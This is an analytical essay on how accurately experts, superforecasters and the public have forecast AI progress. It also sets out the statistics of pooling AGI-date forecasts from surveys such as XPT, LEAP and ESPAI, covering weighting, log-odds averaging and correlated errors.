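Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

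| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups put each one below 50%. For the olympiad, these probabilities would get Brier scores of 1.67 for the experts and 1.91 for the superforecasters (lower is better), both much worse than the 0.5 that a forecast of 50% would get.

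The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations across all 38 questions, which wasn't statistically significant. Those questions also covered weapons and climate technology, so the result doesn't test the experts' lead on AI questions.

The superforecasters' predictions about climate technology were closer than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

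The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow. The AI and climate experts were probably different people, so the climate errors don't prove that the AI experts were just lucky. But we would see the same pattern if people tended to specialise in technologies they already expected to advance a lot.

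Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Neither group's individual members beat a simple formula that continued the recent trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

### LEAP forecasts that events have already overtaken

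LEAP's members answered more recently, and some of their forecasts for 2027 and 2030 have already proved too low. In summer 2025, when the best model had solved 19% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days, they forecast the best AI score on it. In spring 2026 they forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI can complete 80% of the time.

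| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

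The FrontierMath forecasts come from Murphy and colleagues, and the outcomes come from Todd. The 2025 result mildly surprised the experts, whose median answers gave a 25% chance of a score above 41%. It surprised the public more, who gave a 25% chance of a score above 35%. The 2026 result was far above what most people expected. The experts had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years before then.

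Some panelists with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was already over. Others doubted that there was enough good training data, or that the companies cared about mathematics. One mathematician wrote that language models copy patterns in language and might never excel at complex mathematics, so knowing the test's subject well didn't guarantee a good forecast.

The time-horizon forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two groups' medians. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track. If he is right, the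 superforecasters will have been the closest of the three groups, by only six minutes.

Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five and 14% about two. The forecast was much too low, but a gap of three problems is too small to show precisely how far off it was.

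Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd notes that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

Todd concluded from comparisons like these that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The LEAP medians support only part of this ranking. The public was clearly furthest behind on FrontierMath, but superforecasters did about as well as experts there and slightly better on the time horizon. The 2022 tournament gives much stronger evidence that superforecasters lag well behind experts on AI. Todd also compared panels, a published scenario and individual remarks one at a time, without scoring every group on the same questions.

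### Company leaders' misses

Todd suggests that when company leaders promised something within six months, people who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. But bold predictions that worked are easy to remember, and someone who judged leaders by one of those alone would trust them too much. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and the critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

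*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists 11 predictions. Five had been settled by 4 September 2026, and only one of those had come true. Leaders of AI companies made three of the five, and all three failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company, made the prediction that came true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

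These results may still be compatible with Todd's view. On a pass-or-fail list, forecasts count as wrong if they are too early but not if they are too late. If a leader promises something within six months and it takes nine, the forecast is marked wrong, though it was only three months out. A researcher who said it would happen within 20 years would be marked right. The ledger is also limited to "the loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than what leaders usually say, and three cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

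Safety specialists have published more checkable numbers. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. But even forecasters known for early dates have sometimes underestimated the pace. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues also calculated that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own development put events five months ahead of the scenario.

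### What AI researchers predicted in 2016, 2022 and 2024

ESPAI allows a longer check, because its respondents have forecast the same 32 milestones several times. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what had happened by 2023.

The 2016 respondents' forecasts looked impressive. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and Alexander found only one outcome outside the respondents' 90% range (AI still couldn't beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds). The respondents had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right.

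The 2022 respondents did far worse, although the organisers had recruited them from the same two conferences and used the same wording. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none arrived later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

AI had already met some of the milestones that the 2022 respondents placed in the future. They expected AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but it had done so in 2019. They expected it to sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple sorting programs in 2025, but it had done both in 2021. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. But that can't explain why they predicted waits of four to ten years for five other milestones, which ChatGPT met three months after the survey ended.

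Alexander suspects that many people choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Someone who always answers "six years" will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five. The survey partly fits this explanation. Over the six years between the rounds, the median milestone date moved three years later, half the shift that a fixed wait would have produced.

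The 2016 survey's record also looks worse now than it did in 2023, when Alexander could score only the milestones that had happened or were due. That left out the ones that respondents thought were furthest away. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. Judging by the open problems that AI solved in 2026, these forecasts were about 40 and 11 years too late.

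Researchers who answered in December 2024 were wrong by almost as much on a harder milestone. They expected AI to take nearly 30 years, until about 2054, to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but it took 21 months.

Other groups didn't predict this either. LEAP's experts had given AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasting programs gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year. The most striking result of 2026 therefore gives little basis for choosing between the groups.

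The AI programs failed here even though they are now good at other questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that they have probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. If programs and people with strong records both underestimate AI, the cause may be a method they share, such as assuming that surprising changes are rare. It is unlikely to be the social circle of any one group.

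### How little these results show about AGI dates

A dozen results that all came earlier than forecast may amount to only one or two independent surprises. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI ability. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models of the older kind. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and Todd says his forecasts were often about halfway between the two trends. Anyone who did the same would have expected about ten points a year, and that one error would have made their forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons all too low.

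This makes a large difference to how much the XPT results favour the experts. They gave the four AI results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups' understanding of AI progress would then be about 98% confident in the experts. If the four results reflect a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by about three to one, and confidence rises only to 75%. The right figure is probably closer to 75%, because the same kind of language model produced all four results.

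A group that always expects rapid change will also win every comparison in a period of rapid change. To show insight, it would need to recognise slow periods too. The climate forecasts are one reason for caution, and an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus is another. An analysis on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy found that the tournament's participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

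Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a more direct test, using a group that mostly expected AGI soon. It scored the forecasts of the 421 people who answered the open survey run by Dean and Lifland. Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were very close on FrontierMath (they predicted 40%; the actual score was 40.7%) and on a test of machine learning research. The median forecasts were too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on a test of software engineering.

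The open survey's respondents did better on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts, who answered at least six months later and forecast 31%. But LEAP's panelists saw a best score of 19%, while many people in the open survey answered after OpenAI had announced 24% for its o3 model. Those who answered before the announcement did badly. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 beat their median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. A few weeks' difference in when people answered mattered more here than the difference between the two groups.

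Epoch AI found that people in this survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the results aren't strong evidence for early AGI dates. The early group did tend to predict higher test scores. But two people can agree about next year's scores and still be decades apart on AGI if one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hardest parts of real work.

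In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. It didn't report whether accuracy correlated with their forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

Whole jobs have proved harder to automate than tests suggest. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job. AI Forecast Ledger counts this forecast as a failure because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. These figures measure employment, not how well machines read scans. The distinction matters because many definitions of AGI are about replacing workers.

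Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better than forecasts about AI's abilities. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Company revenue is an exception. Even the 421 forecasters, who gave early AGI dates, expected the leading companies to reach annualised revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

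It is therefore unclear how to correct a group's AGI date for its past errors. LEAP's experts expected AI to reach a FrontierMath score of 75% after about five and a half years, and AI passed that score in little more than a year. If they overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor of at least four, their 24-year wait from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to six or less, and AGI would arrive by about 2032. If their AGI forecast is more like their GDP forecast, which was roughly right, 2050 needs no correction. The experts also gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, after seeing many of their early forecasts fail, so some may have already corrected for those errors.

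Some open questions will be better tests because they divide the groups more sharply and concern real-world use instead of test scores. LEAP's experts expect self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2030, while superforecasters expect 8% and the public 12%. If the true figure is near 8%, the experts' higher forecasts for AI will look more like a general habit of expecting fast change. If it is near 20%, they will have been right about a technology that has to work on the streets and win over regulators and customers, which is closer to what AGI would have to do than solving 15 programming problems.

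## How to combine forecasts from different groups

Combining forecasts from several groups into one AGI date requires choosing a formula and a set of weights. Either choice can move the date by years or decades, even if the individual forecasts stay the same. Past accuracy doesn't settle which weights to use, because people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late have been similarly accurate.

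### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues pooled the ESPAI answers in two steps. They first fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This is a family of waiting-time curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and a probability density proportional to:

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

For each person, the researchers chose the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three answers. For example, suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve fits these answers closely, reaching 10% at 4.9 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53.

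They then averaged everyone's curves, which gives a linear pool with equal weights. The general formula is:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is forecaster i's probability of AGI by year t, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula makes sense because if you think one of the forecasters has the right curve, and wᵢ is your probability that it is forecaster i, then F(t) is your own probability of AGI by year t.

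The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of respondents' individual median years. This method is easy to explain and limits the effect of extreme answers, but it uses only one point from each person's probability curve.

Another option is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and this method averages the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and converts the result back into a probability. It gives extreme forecasts much more influence than a linear pool does. In an example from Adamczewski, the linear pool of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. Averaging log-odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

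Averaging log-odds gives extreme answers more weight, which helps if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so confident, but hurts if they just typed a small number. The method also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite. Many ESPAI respondents did, so Adamczewski had to replace the extreme answers with milder ones before using it. He found that the linear pool of the ESPAI data roughly matches a log-odds average with answers limited to between about 10% and 90%. He thought this limit discarded too much, since the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% years.

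### How the biggest group can set the date

Müller and Bostrom reported a median of 2040 for all their respondents, the same as for the AGI conference-goers, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Giving the four groups equal weight produces a later date:

(2048 + 2040 + 2050 + 2050) / 4 = 2047

Weighting the four groups' medians by the number of people invited gives 2048, because nearly half of those invited belonged to the Greek association. Weighting them by the number of replies gives 2045. This still differs from the median of all the replies pooled together, which is 2040, because a pooled median can be far from the average of the groups' medians.

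The AGI specialists got 42% of the weight because their response rate was high, not because Müller and Bostrom chose that weight. The seven-year difference is modest, but these groups' medians were only ten years apart.

### Two groups that disagree by 27 years

The choice of formula matters more when groups disagree more. Suppose that an early group has a median of 3 years from now and a late group has a median of 30 years, and that everyone within a group agrees. Each group also thinks that, as long as AGI hasn't arrived, the chance of its arriving in the next year stays the same (a gamma distribution with k = 1). The probability of AGI within t years is then:

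early group: 1 − 2^(−t/3)

late group: 1 − 2^(−t/30)

If the early group has weight w, the linear pool reaches 50% when:

w × 2^(−t/3) + (1 − w) × 2^(−t/30) = 1/2

To solve this, let x = 2^(−t/30). Then 2^(−t/3) is x¹⁰, and with equal weights the equation becomes:

x¹⁰ + x = 1

Trying values of x between 0 and 1 gives x ≈ 0.835, so t = −30 × log₂(0.835), or about 7.8 years. The early group gives AGI an 83.5% chance of arriving by then and the late group gives it 16.5%, for an average of 50%. The table shows the results for other weights and formulas.

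| Years until a 50% chance | Early group has 3/4 | Equal weights | Early group has 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.4 | 7.8 | 17.9 |
| Average of log-odds | 4.8 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Average of the two medians | 9.8 | 16.5 | 23.3 |
| Median of individual medians | 3 | Anything from 3 to 30 | 30 |

With equal weights, the linear pool's median is less than half the average of the two groups' medians. The early group is almost certain that AGI will come within 15 years, so it contributes nearly all of its 50 percentage points by then, and the late group has to add very little for the pool to reach 50%.

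The weights matter as much as the formula. A survey organiser who raised the early group's share of the sample from a quarter to three quarters would move the linear pool's median from 17.9 years to 4.4. Once one group has three quarters of the weight, the other has little effect on the median. Even if every member of the late group switched to "never", the median would only rise from 4.4 years to about 4.8. The median of individual medians shifts even more, from 30 years to 3, as the early group's share passes one half.

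*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, notes that averaging the years at each probability can give narrower and better-calibrated forecasts than averaging the probabilities at each year (the linear pool). In this example, averaging the years does give a narrower forecast, with 10% and 90% points 2.5 and 55 years away, compared with 0.9 and 70 years for the linear pool.

But averaging years requires everyone to name a year for every probability, which people who doubt that AGI will ever come can't honestly do. One enormous answer can also distort the average, as with the mean wait of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. And when two groups hold incompatible theories, averaging their years produces a narrow forecast centred between them, which isn't an improvement. In the example, the groups put the chance of AGI within a year at about 21% and 2%, so someone unsure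 which to believe should put it at about 11%, but averaging the years gives 4%.

### What mattered most in the ESPAI reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI data and varied three choices that affect the forecast dates: which type of curve to fit to each person's answers, how to pool the curves, and how to treat the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL).

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
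|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His reconstruction puts the median for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The type of curve fitted to each person's answers mattered least. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three answers, and Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the pooled forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

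For the median year, combining the two questions mattered most. Adamczewski notes that when he kept the questions separate, his methods and the original ones gave very similar median years. In a rough check, drawing straight lines between the published points and averaging the two curves with equal weight gives a 50% chance by about 2080. The real curves probably bend in a way that makes the date a little earlier, so even the original linear pool would give a date in the 2070s if it weighted both questions equally.

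The pooling method had its largest effect far from the 50% point. Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either the tasks curve or the occupations curve. An average of two curves can't reach 80% before both of them do, so most of that change must come from his use of the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the average.

He found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted. The median probability is lower than the average in the early years and higher later. For 2040, for example, a large majority of respondents gave FAOL a very low probability, but a minority gave it a high one. That minority raises the average, while the median stays very low because the median respondent is in the majority. For dates centuries away, most respondents give FAOL a high probability, and the minority who still don't expect it pull the average below the median.

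The median gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Adamczewski chose it only for this mathematical convenience. He rated its effect on the numbers as high and his confidence that it was an improvement as very low. The average is probably better for someone planning for an early AGI, because the median can hide a substantial minority who expect it soon.

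The change Adamczewski was most confident about was showing how widely the respondents disagree, which doesn't affect the pooled dates. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The much narrower band in Grace and colleagues' charts shows how precisely they know the average respondent's view. They warn that it narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers came to agree.

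### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts from different surveys can be combined only if they are about the same event. If one group gives a probability of a superhuman AI researcher by 2035 and another gives a probability of AGI by 2035, the average isn't an estimate of the probability of either event.

Sometimes an analyst can translate one milestone into another by adding an estimate of the delay between them. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2028, a 30% chance that it will arrive in 2032, and a 20% chance that it will come after 2040. She also thinks that AGI will follow either two or six years later, with equal probability. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2034 is:

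0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65%

Using her forecast for the AI researcher without translating it would give 80%. The delay is also a forecast, and it should ideally come from the same person, because someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will usually expect a short delay. An analyst who applies the same delay to every forecast adds their own opinion to each one.

A reader who can't estimate the delay between two milestones may still be able to use the definitions to set a limit. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Anyone's probability for ESPAI's version of HLMI should therefore be no higher than their probability for Müller and Bostrom's easier version by the same year. But the gap between forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) shows that groups of respondents can break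 such rules by decades, so the reliability of these limits depends on how much attention respondents paid to the definitions.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site such as Metaculus has to define AGI by something it can check, which makes the target narrower than most people's idea of AGI and therefore easier to reach. They give the site's median in early 2026 as about 2033, and think the narrower target probably makes dates from such sites earlier than those from surveys. If so, anyone who pooled the two without an adjustment would mistake a difference in definition for a difference in opinion.

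Forecasts also need matching conditions and survey dates. LEAP's conditional probabilities have to be multiplied by 80% before they can be pooled with ESPAI's. The 2023 ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the median moves to the year in which the original forecast reached 55%, since 10% + half of the remaining 90% is 55%. This adjustment makes the forecast later, while most of the news about AI since 2023 has moved forecasts earlier. There is no formula for how the respondents would react to that news, so it is usually better to leave an old survey out than to adjust it.

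### Why 1,714 researchers may count as five

Large surveys look authoritative partly because random errors cancel out when many people answer. Errors that people share don't cancel. Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors were independent, it would be σ² / n. The correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose size is:

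n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023 count as 1,714 / 343.6, or about five, independent forecasters. They would count as about 20 at a correlation of 0.05 and about two at 0.5. Adding people to the survey soon stops helping because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2 that limit is five, and the first 100 researchers already count as 4.8.

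If a typical researcher's date is wrong by 20 years, the average of 1,714 independent dates would be wrong by about half a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be wrong by about nine years. The published confidence interval covers only the half-year error, because it measures how much the result would change if the organisers drew another sample from the same field.

Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI dates, and 0.2 is only an illustration. The correlation can't be estimated from the survey, because if all researchers are 15 years too late for the same reason, their answers will be spread out exactly as they would be if the field were right on average. Measuring the shared error requires comparing the forecasts with the actual outcome, and there will be only one outcome for AGI.

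The correlation probably isn't small. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people can see one another's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the crowd can perform worse. AI forecasters constantly read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, because surveys, markets and models all moved the same way. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors similar.

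A newer source of shared error, described in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), is that many forecasters may privately consult the same AI model. They would look independent because none had seen another's forecast, but a mistake by the model could affect all of them. The risk extends to summaries of the forecasts. Language models wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' review, and the team says it watched for blind spots that the models might share.

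The best argument for asking several groups is that people in the same field tend to share errors. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each field and none between fields, 50 people from each of two fields count as about nine independent forecasters in total. The 1,714 researchers from one field count as only about five.

The benefit of averaging depends on the groups making different mistakes. *Forecasting* describes a simple version of this idea, called bracketing. Suppose two groups forecast 2030 and 2050, which average to 2040. If AGI arrives in 2035, the groups are wrong by 5 and 15 years, an average of 10, while the pooled date is wrong by only 5. If AGI arrives in 2060, they are wrong by 30 and 10 years, an average of 20, and the pooled date is also wrong by 20. Averaging helps when the truth lies between the groups' forecasts. On most AI tests of recent years, the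 truth lay outside them because nearly every group's forecast was too low.

### How much weight each group should get

Giving every person the same weight requires no opinion about who knows best, and it is the right policy for describing what a population believes. But when it is used to predict AGI, the forecast depends on how many people were recruited from each group. If LEAP pooled all its members this way, the public would have 78% of the weight and the superforecasters 3%, because those are their shares of the panel.

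Giving each group equal weight prevents this, and the mathematics of shared error supports doing so. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.2, 1,714 researchers count as 5.0 independent forecasters and 60 superforecasters as 4.7. If the two groups' errors were also equally large and independent of each other, the best weights would be about 52% and 48%. But someone has to decide what counts as a group. In the example with medians of 3 and 30 years, an analyst who split the early group into "company staff" and "safety specialists" would raise its total weight from a half to two thirds. Even with the same forecasts, the pooled median would fall from 7.8 years to 5.1.

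Weighting experts by their past accuracy is another option, and it sounds fairer. In the best-known version, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts also answer extra questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, giving a range for each. The analyst scores them on whether the truth falls inside their ranges as often as it should and on how narrow the ranges are. Experts with better scores get more weight, and those who score too badly get none.

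In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues report that weighting forecasters by their track records can substantially improve forecasts of short-term events. They also give some evidence for treating groups differently on AI. In an experiment the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters were not.

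Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored would hardly change the pooled date, because people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late did about equally well. Sarma and colleagues say that extending such weights to distant events is an open problem. They see "no empirical basis" for deciding how much AI expertise should count relative to forecasting skill.

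The weights also depend on how the analyst interprets each group's record. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 45.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 20.5%. Equal weights produce a combined forecast of 33%. But the experts had a better record on four AI results. If the analyst treats those results as one surprise and gives experts three quarters of the weight, the combined forecast is 39%. If the analyst treats them as independent and gives experts nearly all the weight, it is 45%. The same scores can therefore support any forecast from 33% to 45%, a range about half as wide as the gap between the two groups.

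Some people rely on one group's forecast instead of pooling several. This can be sensible if the other groups know very little, and *Forecasting* cites evidence that a small, select crowd can do especially well by combining some diversity with a minimum level of expertise. But a group has to be much more accurate than the others to justify ignoring them. Suppose one group's typical error is 10 years, another's is 20, and the errors are unrelated. A simple average of their dates has a typical error of about 11 years, slightly worse than the better group alone. Giving the better group 80% of the weight and the other 20% reduces the error to about 9 years. With these error sizes, the worse group should get some weight unless the two groups' errors have a correlation of at least 0.5.

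People seldom know which group is twice as accurate, and they are tempted to choose the one whose date they already believed. Relying only on company staff or only on academics also leaves nothing to offset that group's shared error.

### Keeping the groups apart

The remaining option is to report each group separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public. Readers can then see the disagreement and choose their own weights. Adamczewski objects that most readers will remember only one number, and that separate results make it easier to pick the one that suits them. Most citations of ESPAI give only the HLMI date, which fits this pattern.

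Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting forecasts by the theory behind them instead of by who made them. They describe three camps. The first expects today's methods to reach AGI by the early 2030s if companies keep scaling them up. The second thinks AGI needs new ideas and expects it between the mid-2030s and the 2050s or later. The third may agree with either about the technology but expects the economy to change slowly. Averaging these views can produce a date that none of the theories predicts. The review recommends that governments test their plans against each theory and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks.

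Sorting forecasts by theory avoids having to decide how much weight to give economists relative to superforecasters, but the theories themselves still need weights. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for what each theory predicts, and that depends on how likely it thinks each theory is to be right.

It may not need precise weights, though. Suppose that preparing for AGI before 2030 would cost $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage if it came, so that preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. If one group puts the chance at 15% and another at 40%, the government should prepare whichever group it trusts, and pooling is unnecessary. If the groups say 5% and 40%, the weight w on the second group matters:

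5% + w × 35% > 10%

This is true whenever w is more than one seventh. The government can't know whether the second group deserves 30% or 70% of the weight, but it only has to decide whether the group has a better than one-in-seven chance of being right.
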